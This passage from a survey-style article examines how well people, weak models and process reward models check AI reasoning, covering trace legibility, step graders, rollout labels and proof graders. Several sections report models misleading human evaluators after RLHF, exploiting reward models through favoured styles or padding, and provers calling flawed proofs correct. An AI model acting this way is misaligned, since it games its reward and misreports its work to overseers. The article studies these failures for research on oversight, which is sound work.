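The study used 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. A model's accuracy correlated negatively with its transfer utility (−0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for trace length). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for transfer utility. Longer traces tended to help more, so the pressure to make reasoning shorter and cheaper may also make it harder for a weaker reader to follow.

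The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy, but first and third for transfer utility. The rank correlation across the 12 models' overall results is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The evidence that more accurate models write less legible traces is therefore weak, although an accurate model can clearly write traces that are of little use to weaker readers.

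The researchers also had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and edited the rest to match. On the maths problems, traces from models with high transfer utility were easier to judge. When Phi-3-Mini was the judge, transfer utility correlated with precision (the share of its flags that were right) at 0.90 for the planted errors and 0.87 for the natural ones. After adjusting for length, the correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.48.

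The link disappeared on the science questions. For planted errors, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after adjusting for length. For natural errors, it was negative even before adjustment. The researchers think this is because checking graduate-level science requires facts that a small model doesn't have and can't work out from the trace. They also stress that their results are correlations, so training a model to write traces with higher transfer utility might not make it easier to monitor.

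### People and persuasive wrong answers

People can be misled in much the same way as models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training makes this worse. It compares small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve of.

In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, along with the model's argument for it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong output.

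| Task | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the story questions, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

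These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the training. For example, the model's input included so little of each story that it often lacked the information needed to answer. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, but they did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues' figures therefore still show that people under time pressure accept many wrong answers with persuasive arguments, but they are poor evidence that normal training produces such arguments.

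### People shown reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested actual reasoning traces on people who mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

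| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These figures are less damning than the paper's abstract, which describes traces as "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so if anything the trace helped, though it didn't help them catch errors. Only the arguments for and against lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points. With 25 people in each group, the 6.6-point gain in overall accuracy from seeing the trace could easily be due to chance.

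Participants judged answers less accurately when they said that the trace had helped them see how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right.

Reasoning can also lead people to give too little weight to what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants made decisions with advice from an AI. Showing them its full reasoning raised their agreement with it from 88.7% to 90.7%. When participants had relevant information and knew that the AI lacked it, agreement rose more, from 77.3% to 81.7%. A brief version of the reasoning had almost the same effect as a long one, so the extra detail probably didn't persuade participants.

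### Which errors people notice

People find some errors much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one model's moral judgment of a scene, with an image and the model's reasoning. Some traces were sound, and others had a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound traces.

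Six AI models had the same difficulty with missing steps, catching 30% to 68% of the omissions but 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to know what should have been there. One model found 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, without raising more false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised this to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound traces.

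Omissions were also the most common flaw in model reasoning that no one had tampered with. But not every omission is a mistake, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

People also reported errors less often in traces written confidently (40.5%) than in those written in a hedged style (50.4%). These figures appear to include traces without errors, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms, but Park and colleagues found the largest effect on omissions. The confident tone did not make people agree with the model more or say that they trusted it more.

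People can be very good at finding errors in an easier setting. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short solutions to maths, factual and logic problems, some with a single planted error, in six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with an explicit plan, they identified the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound solutions. Even so, slightly more people preferred the format with the plan (26%) than the plain one (22%).

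Judging from the percentages, each format probably had only about 20 to 25 readings with an error, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The solutions averaged about four steps, and Lim and colleagues chose errors they could trace to one step, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the question. Locating errors was much harder in the physics solutions, even for experts who had the reference answer.

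## Can a model trained to grade each step tell right reasoning from wrong?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so that a person doesn't have to check every line. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. PRMs find many of the errors in school and competition mathematics, but published ones do much worse on the hardest problems. Depending on how the developers labelled the training data, a high score may mean that the step is correct, or only that solutions containing it usually reach the right answer.

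### What the two kinds of model learn

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They built both kinds of model in nearly the same way. Each takes the question and the solution so far and predicts "correct" or "incorrect" after every step, without a reference answer.

The two models differ in their training labels. For the outcome reward model, every step of a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer matched the reference. For the process reward model, a step was labeled correct only if human annotators had found no major mistake up to that point.

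Suppose a solution has four steps and the second is false, but the final answer is right. The outcome labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the process labels are 1, 0, 0, 0. If the same false step leads to a wrong answer, the outcome labels change to 0, 0, 0, 0 and the process labels stay the same. The outcome reward model therefore learns to estimate the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, and the process reward model learns to estimate the chance that every step so far is correct.

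Many later PRMs score each step on its own, so comparing whole solutions requires a way to combine the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score rₜ as the predicted probability that step t contains no error, given the question and the steps so far. It then multiplies the scores:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T

The main alternative to multiplying the step scores is to take the lowest one, R = min(r₁, …, r_T). If ten steps each score 0.95, the product is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95.

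The product of the step scores estimates the chance that the whole solution is sound, so it falls as a solution gets longer. Thirty steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.21. A four-step solution with three steps at 0.95 and one doubtful step at 0.40 gives 0.34, so the product ranks it above the thirty-step solution. Ranking by the minimum step score reverses the order, because the four-step solution's minimum is 0.40 and the thirty-step solution's is 0.95. The choice may matter little in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the solutions picked by a process reward model had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

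### Early results with human labels

Uesato and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each method chose one of 96 solutions to each problem. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were right.

| Training, and method of choosing an attempt | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a false step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers only; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
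| Imitation of worked solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions; outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions; PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but more of those right answers came with a false step. One problem asks how many face masks a character uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model's solution includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but reaches the correct answer, 12. The percentages in the last column are rough because the raters often disagreed. For the 19.8% figure, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

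The outcome reward model filtered out false steps almost as well as the process reward model (PRM), although its training labels didn't cover individual steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to maths problems like these, where a false step rarely leads to the right answer.

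On harder problems, solutions that reach the right answer contain false steps much more often. *ProcessBench* (2024) collected solutions by language models and had people mark the first error in each, if there was one. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a false step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (a set of competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. If an outcome reward model were trained on solutions like those for Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions labeled "correct" would contain faulty reasoning.

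Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, moved from school problems to the MATH dataset and used far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. To get the most from the annotators' time, the researchers mainly showed them "convincing" wrong-answer solutions, meaning ones the current PRM had scored highly. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

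For the main test, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and had the PRM pick one per problem. It picked a right answer more often than a majority vote or an outcome reward model did, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's picks, unlike the PRM's, got slightly worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the outcome reward model scored highly.

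These large models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels did best. Next were those trained on whole-solution labels that depended on whether the large PRM accepted every step, followed by those trained on labels that depended on the final answer. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a final-answer check marks as correct.

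However, the 78.2% is the share of final answers that were right. Nobody checked how many of the chosen solutions were valid throughout, and the PRM missed some false steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counts five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable outcomes, and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6. The PRM gave the false step a high score because it reads like ordinary counting.

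### Where the step labels come from

Human labeling is slow, and it takes longer as the work gets harder. *Hard2Verify*, the set of very hard mathematics problems, took over 500 hours of expert work for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step, including reviews. Human labels also depend on what the annotators see. PRM800K's annotators could see the correct final answer, which helps to resolve misunderstandings but might also make it easier to overlook a false step in a solution that reaches that answer.

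Formal tools can label reasoning steps as right or wrong without human graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof language Lean to train a model that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. An earlier project, FOVER, used Z3 for logic problems and Isabelle for proofs. These tools check the formal version of a step, so their labels are good for the prose version only if the two mean the same thing.

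A model can also label steps by checking them repeatedly. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times without a reference answer, and took a majority vote on each step. They then trained a smaller model on the results. On ProcessBench it scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a model trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose labels came from a checker with the right answer. (The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding errors with passing sound solutions.)

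The lead over labels made with the right answer is small, but surprisingly, having the answer didn't help the checker more. Rahman and colleagues explain that the checker focused on the outcome when it had the answer, so it accepted false steps in solutions with right answers and rejected sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. The monitors in the physics study made the same mistakes when they had a reference answer.

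The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched on 76%. Voting removes mistakes that a checker makes occasionally. If the checker misjudges a step 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent, a majority vote of 16 attempts will be wrong less than 3% of the time. But if it misjudges a step 70% of the time, the vote will be wrong about 93% of the time, and the PRM will learn the mistake.

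That may be why voting helped so little on harder material. *Hard2Verify* combined up to 16 quick checks by one open model, and the resulting verdicts were barely better than a single check.

### What a rollout measures

The other common method needs a final answer but no judgment of the steps. Developers cut a solution off after a step, have a model continue from there K times, and count how many continuations, or rollouts, reach the right answer. The label for step sₜ is

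label(sₜ) = (number of continuations from sₜ that reach the right answer) / K

Some developers turn this share into a yes-or-no label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the share itself as the target, so if six of eight continuations succeed, the PRM learns to score the step 0.75.

This share can differ greatly from the step's validity. It can be high after a slip in an easy sum if the model usually corrects the slip a line later, and low after a correct first step on a very hard problem if the model rarely finishes the problem.

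| Step | Continuations with the right answer | Label | Is the step true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in an easy sum, usually repaired later | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | No |
| Correct first step on a very hard problem | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Yes |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both labels are wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of mistake in practice. The team, which works on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that PRMs trained on labels from rollouts usually performed worse and generalised less well than those trained on labels from people or from a model acting as judge.

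*SCAN* (2025) treats the problem as noise in the labels and tries to clean them. Noise does explain part of the problem. With only eight continuations, a step with an even chance of success gets a label of 1/8 or less, or 7/8 or more, about 7% of the time. But in the two examples, the problem would remain even with a million continuations, because more continuations give a better estimate of the step's chance of success without showing whether the step is valid.

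The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution. A stronger model would correct more mistakes and finish more hard problems, so both labels would rise even though the steps were the same.

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on rollouts measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. *Hard2Verify* describes PRMs in general this way, but the PRM800K annotators judged the steps themselves. Uesato and colleagues combined the two criteria in their instructions to annotators, defining a major mistake as a step that was incorrect or that the solution would have to undo to reach the right answer.

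### Which steps made a difference

Rollouts are better suited to measuring how much a step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance that the model reaches a given answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model adds step a. The researchers used 50 continuations at each step to estimate how likely small Qwen models were to reach their original answer.

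In one trace on a geometry problem, the model writes two sentences that look equally important, each asking whether it has made an error. After the first, its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. After the second, it finds a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten points. Models that simply read the traces and rated each step were bad at identifying these steps. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the labels. Training a model as a critic for this task helped, mainly on solutions with wrong answers.

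| Trained critics, same kinds of problem as in training | Wrong-answer solutions | Right-answer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (random ranking gives about 0.02) | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Approximate ceiling set by noisy labels | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of their top 0.5% of picks that really mattered | 55–60% | 8–16% |

Even the result for wrong answers may overstate how well the critics do. Du and colleagues note that the decisive step in these solutions is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to guess.

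These results measure how important a step is, not whether it is valid, so they don't show that a PRM can't recognise a false step. A step can be true and logically necessary and still have zero advantage, because the model would have taken it anyway. The results matter more for PRMs trained on rollouts, because their labels are estimates of V. If the text seldom shows which steps changed V, these PRMs may learn to predict V from something else, such as how hard the problem looks.

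The same study gives a reason to think this could happen. The smallest Qwen model was more likely than not to get the answer right from the first step onwards in 61% of its solutions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 24% with the mode off. In such solutions, labels based on rollouts would be high for most steps, whether or not those steps were true.

### Finding the first false step

Choosing a solution with the right answer is an indirect test of a step grader. ProcessBench tests it directly, with 3,400 cases in which the grader must name the first false step or state that there is none. The score, called F1, is

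F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the grader names the exact step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A grader that passes everything has a = 0 and scores zero. One that locates 40% of errors and passes 90% of sound solutions scores about 55%.

In the first results, PRMs did poorly on problems unlike those they were trained on. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that they often did worse than general-purpose models prompted to criticise each step. They also did worse than a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues' own PRM later did much better. Its largest version, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3, then the best result.

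On *Hard2Verify*, the same PRM scored 37.3. This benchmark has 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so there is usually no short answer for a grader to recognise.

| Balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-5 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Is this step correct? | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Is the whole solution correct? | 0.67 | 0.90 |
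| Which step is the first false one, if any? | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The paper says the PRM scored well below random guessing on the last task, but that comparison assumes a guesser would be right half the time. The solutions have about nine steps each, so someone who flagged half the solutions at random and then guessed a step in each would find the wrong step in only about 5% of the faulty solutions, for an F1 of about 10. So the PRM did find real errors, though far fewer than GPT-5 did.

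Stricter marking may explain some of the drop from 78.3 to 37.3. The experts counted a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification or followed from an earlier mistake. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one value. A fairly strong open model, prompted to grade the steps, accepted this one. Weaker graders passed nearly every step, so they rarely rejected sound work and almost never caught an error.

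*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses both benchmarks and distinguishes three mistakes that a single score would combine: passing a faulty solution, rejecting a sound one, and flagging a faulty solution at the wrong step. A developer could make the grader stricter so that it passes fewer faulty solutions, but it might then reject more sound ones. Strictness alone won't help a grader that can't tell which step is false, a common problem for the monitors in the physics study too.

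Models that grade reasoning steps still need good labels, even with better training methods. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that scored 9.2% higher on ProcessBench than ordinary step-by-step training on the same data. But Qwen's process reward model (PRM), trained on far more labelled steps, still had the best overall score, and a PRM trained on automatically inferred labels scored very low.

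Research-level proofs may need more grades than "correct" and "incorrect". *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instructs a model to mark each step as verified, open or flawed. The model must demonstrate a specific flaw to mark a step as flawed, and it leaves a step open if it can neither confirm nor refute it. It also must not pass a step by supplying a different proof of the same claim. This rule prevents a mistake built into rollouts, which credit a step when a separate continuation from it reaches the right answer.

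### Drifting towards the answer, and rewarding style

A process reward model (PRM) can unintentionally turn into an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that in a significant proportion of solutions, existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the step that stated the final answer. A system that ranks solutions by their lowest score is then largely ranking them by how plausible the answer looks.

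The Qwen researchers link this drift to the usual practice of tuning PRMs by how often they pick a solution with the right final answer. Like an outcome reward, that measure ignores false steps. Tests like ProcessBench counter the drift because they penalise a PRM for accepting a false step even when the final answer is right.

A PRM's score also causes problems when it becomes the reward in training. DeepSeek-AI had avoided learned reward models because it feared that its model would exploit them, and Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) show this happening in *VeriGate*. When they trained a model to maximise its combined PRM score, the score rose but the share of right answers stayed flat. They describe how a model can raise its score by using a style or template that the PRM happens to rate highly.

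The PRM was also less reliable on harder problems. Its scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, but many solutions with right answers got low scores on DAPO-MATH-17k, a harder set. Training a model with such a PRM could discourage correct work on the problems where the model most needs guidance.

DeepSeek-R1's training method compares attempts within a group, so a model learns nothing when they all fail. If the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, all the attempts fail in about 72% of groups of 16. VeriGate uses the PRM only for these groups. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it relies on the check on the final answer.

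For a group of failures, VeriGate credits each step with its own PRM score plus the scores of all the steps after it:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

It then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If a trick raises every cⱼ in the group by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the increase. Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove this, and report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one.

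The proof covers a narrow kind of exploitation, though. A style that appears in only some attempts still earns those attempts more credit, and extra length can too. If every step scores 0.8, the first step of a three-step attempt gets 2.4, and the first step of a six-step attempt gets 4.8. By the formula alone, a model could gain by padding its solutions with harmless steps.

*Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM in a way that makes its mistakes less harmful. The method keeps the steps of a failed attempt that come before the first one scoring 0.5 or lower, then has a stronger model finish the solution. The PRM's scores determine only where to cut, and the reward comes from checking the new final answer. Cutting too early discards some good steps. If the cut comes too late, the stronger model has to recover from an error, and the training data may then include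 a solution with a false step and a right answer.

Training with PRM rewards sometimes works. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the verdicts of a PRM that writes out its reasons, and the model averaged 47.4% accuracy on six maths benchmarks. The same model averaged 43.9% when its reward came from known answers. But the model also exploited the PRM, so they had to add safeguards, including a requirement that each response give a single final answer with nothing after it.

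### Beyond mathematics

The first evidence of transfer came from school science exams. Lightman and colleagues' PRM, trained only on maths, picked right answers to 80.0% of recent Advanced Placement chemistry questions and 86.7% of the physics questions, compared with 71.7% and 82.2% for majority voting. The PRM got five more of the 60 chemistry questions right and two more of the 45 physics questions. Many of these questions involve calculation, so they are fairly similar to maths problems.

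*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most PRM research concerns formal reasoning. It studies systems that look up documents while they reason, where a correct step must follow logically and also have support in the retrieved text, so its PRM judges both.

Doctors' notes and laboratory protocols can also be wrong because they leave something out, and scoring each written step would miss the omission. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) therefore describes a separate score for completeness. In one example, a step with an invented treatment plan, including ibuprofen and a neck brace, scored 0.0067, and the omission of an MRI scan lowered the completeness score to 0.11. *BioPRM* (2026) has its model judge each step of a biological protocol, name the type of error, and give a separate verdict on the whole protocol. The whole protocol might fail, for example,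 if a late step needs a sample that an earlier step used up.

Agents that act over many steps are even harder to grade. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome. This estimate has the same flaw as rollouts, because if an agent deletes the wrong file but usually restores it later, the deletion will get a good score.

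FOVER offers the most surprising evidence of transfer. Its PRMs learned from formal logic and proofs, and then got better at judging ordinary maths, general-knowledge questions and reasoning about everyday language. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain this with a mathematical guarantee. Simplified, it is

error on new tasks ≤ error on the training labels + Δ + D + terms that shrink with more data

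Δ is the share of training labels that are wrong, which should be small when a formal tool supplies the labels. D is the total variation distance between the training steps and the new ones, meaning the largest difference in how often the two sources produce any given kind of step.

The inequality shows that perfect labels are not enough if the new steps look different from the training steps. But it can't explain FOVER's results, because nearly all of the training steps are in formal notation and nearly all of the new ones are in ordinary prose, so D is close to 1. The guarantee then allows an error rate of up to 100%, a bound that holds for any grader. Rahman and Alsharari report that their bounds are tight in experiments, which is hard to reconcile with this definition of D. Until someone finds a better explanation, the only way to know whether a PRM works on a new kind of task is to test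 it against reliable step labels for that task.

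## What do verifiers add when they check the work themselves?

A process reward model reads a solution and predicts whether each step is right. Other verifiers do some work of their own, by writing out criticisms, solving the problem again, running the program or checking a formal proof. A pass means something different in each case, because the checks rely on different things.

| Check | What it relies on | What a pass establishes without trusting the trace |
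|---|---|---|
| A model writes a critique | The critic's knowledge and attention | This critic found no fault |
| A model solves the problem again | The second solver's knowledge, and how far its errors differ from the first one's | Two attempts reached the same answer |
| Execution or measurement | A machine, or the world | The result holds for the cases tried |
| A formal proof checker | The checker's code, the axioms and the formal statement | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

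In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that the less feedback depends on independent evidence, the more prone it is to shared errors and exploitation. By that standard the last two checks are the best, but they need something to run or a statement in a formal language, and a lot of work includes neither.

### Critics and second solvers

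A critique is easy to confirm if it is specific. For example, a critic might point out that a proof divides by x − y when x equals y. If the critic reports no errors, how much to trust that verdict depends on how often this critic misses errors.

Models can be too confident or too doubtful about their own work. The small models that Agrawal and colleagues tested called their own solutions sound far too often. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude was at first sceptical of its own finding about the Riemann zeta function, and reached the result only after some encouraging prompts. Encouragement could also push a model into accepting a false result, so it matters that Anthropic released a formal version of the proof.

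A second solver doesn't have to see the trace, so a fluent but false argument in it can't mislead the solver. Agreement between two solvers is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent, and it is weakest on questions with two possible answers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas are hard to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the computation, exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). This difference suggests that the arguments are separate. But both teams were trying to prove the same conjecture, so two faulty proofs would also have agreed, and each proof still needs its own check.

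### Are models better at checking than at solving?

Researchers call the difference between the two abilities the generation-verification gap, and they use the name for two nearly opposite quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) has a model attempt each problem K times and a verifier choose one attempt. The gap is

Pass@K − success rate

where Pass@K is the share of problems with at least one right attempt, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier chooses a right one. If ten attempts include a right answer on 90 problems out of 100, and the verifier picks a right one on 70, the gap is 20 points. Here a large gap is bad, because the verifier is missing right answers that the model has already found.

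In the other usage, a large gap is good, because it means the model checks better than it solves. *The Future of Facts* has a version of this for a model that checks its own answers. Let g be the share of questions it answers correctly, a the share of right answers it accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

Δ = g × a + (1 − g) × b − g

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly, accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones has a gap of 0.54 + 0.28 − 0.60 = 0.22. If it accepts everything, the gap is zero. But a model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can still have a large gap. If it answers 20% correctly and rejects everything, its gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For its experiments, the paper uses balanced accuracy, which gives such a model 0.5.

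To see how the gap arises, the researchers taught eight small open models from four families invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. All the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. At some points in training, they recognised facts well above chance but could produce almost none. With more training the gap usually closed, because the models became good at both. It reopened when training moved on to unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to produce the old facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

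GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. The researchers asked the models for share-index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and separately asked them to accept true values and reject altered ones. The models could do neither for events with little coverage. With more coverage they could check values but not supply them, and with a lot of coverage they could do both. A verifier therefore doesn't help with events that had little coverage.

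A model can even become less reliable at checking answers than at giving them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version during training, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Such a model, used as a verifier, would pass an outdated answer that it would no longer give itself. The researchers expect this to happen in practice because real updates seldom include an explicit statement that the old fact is now false.

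These questions test memory, and the gap has a different source when the work is a computation. For written mathematical proofs, the gap seems not to have existed until recently. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declared a proof valid even when it had obvious logical flaws. They tried to create the gap through training.

### Grading proofs, and grading the grades

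DeepSeek's method has three parts: a grader that scores proofs, a reviewer that checks whether the grader's criticisms are real, and a prover that learns from both. None of them has access to a reference solution.

The team collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems that ask for a proof and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader had to list the problems it found and then give its own score. If the experts' score is s and the grader's is s′, the reward was

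1 − |s′ − s|

The list of problems doesn't affect this reward. Suppose a proof omits one minor case and the experts give it 0.5. A grader that also gives it 0.5 gets the full reward, even if it lists an arithmetic slip that isn't there.

The reviewer closes this loophole. Mathematicians marked a set of the grader's critiques on whether the problems they described existed and justified the grader's score, and the team trained the reviewer to predict those marks. The team then multiplied the grader's reward by the reviewer's mark, so inventing a criticism lowered the grader's reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

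The grader was trained to score well with the same reviewer that measured that rise, so the figure may be too high. The grader's scores did not become more accurate, so the extra training apparently improved the reasons for its verdicts but not the verdicts themselves. Better reasons still help a person who checks the grader's work and a prover that has to repair the proof.

DeepSeek then trained the prover, using the grader's score as the reward. One problem soon appeared. When the prover had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. So the team made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

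R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Now s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the reviewer's mark for the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
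| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover earns the most reward by fixing a flaw, and if it can't, it earns more by admitting the flaw than by not mentioning it. But these incentives depend on the grader. If the grader misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a prover that also misses it can get the full reward.

The grader therefore had to improve as the prover did, but experts took longer to label proofs as the errors became subtler, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The grader wrote many separate critiques of each new proof, and the reviewer checked each critique that reported a problem several times. A critique was upheld if most of these reviews confirmed it. If enough critiques with the lowest score were upheld, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was upheld, the proof got 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced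 human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels matched expert judgment well, but they give no agreement rate.

This rule catches subtle errors better than the majority votes that produced ScalePRM's training labels. If a single critique has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, a majority vote would almost always pass the proof. But if 64 critiques are independent, at least one will notice the flaw 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9% of the time, and the reviewer can then confirm it. The 64 critiques will also produce many false alarms, which the rule relies on the reviewer to reject. If the grader is unable to recognise an error, writing more critiques doesn't help, and the faulty proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

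### How the grades compare with experts' grades

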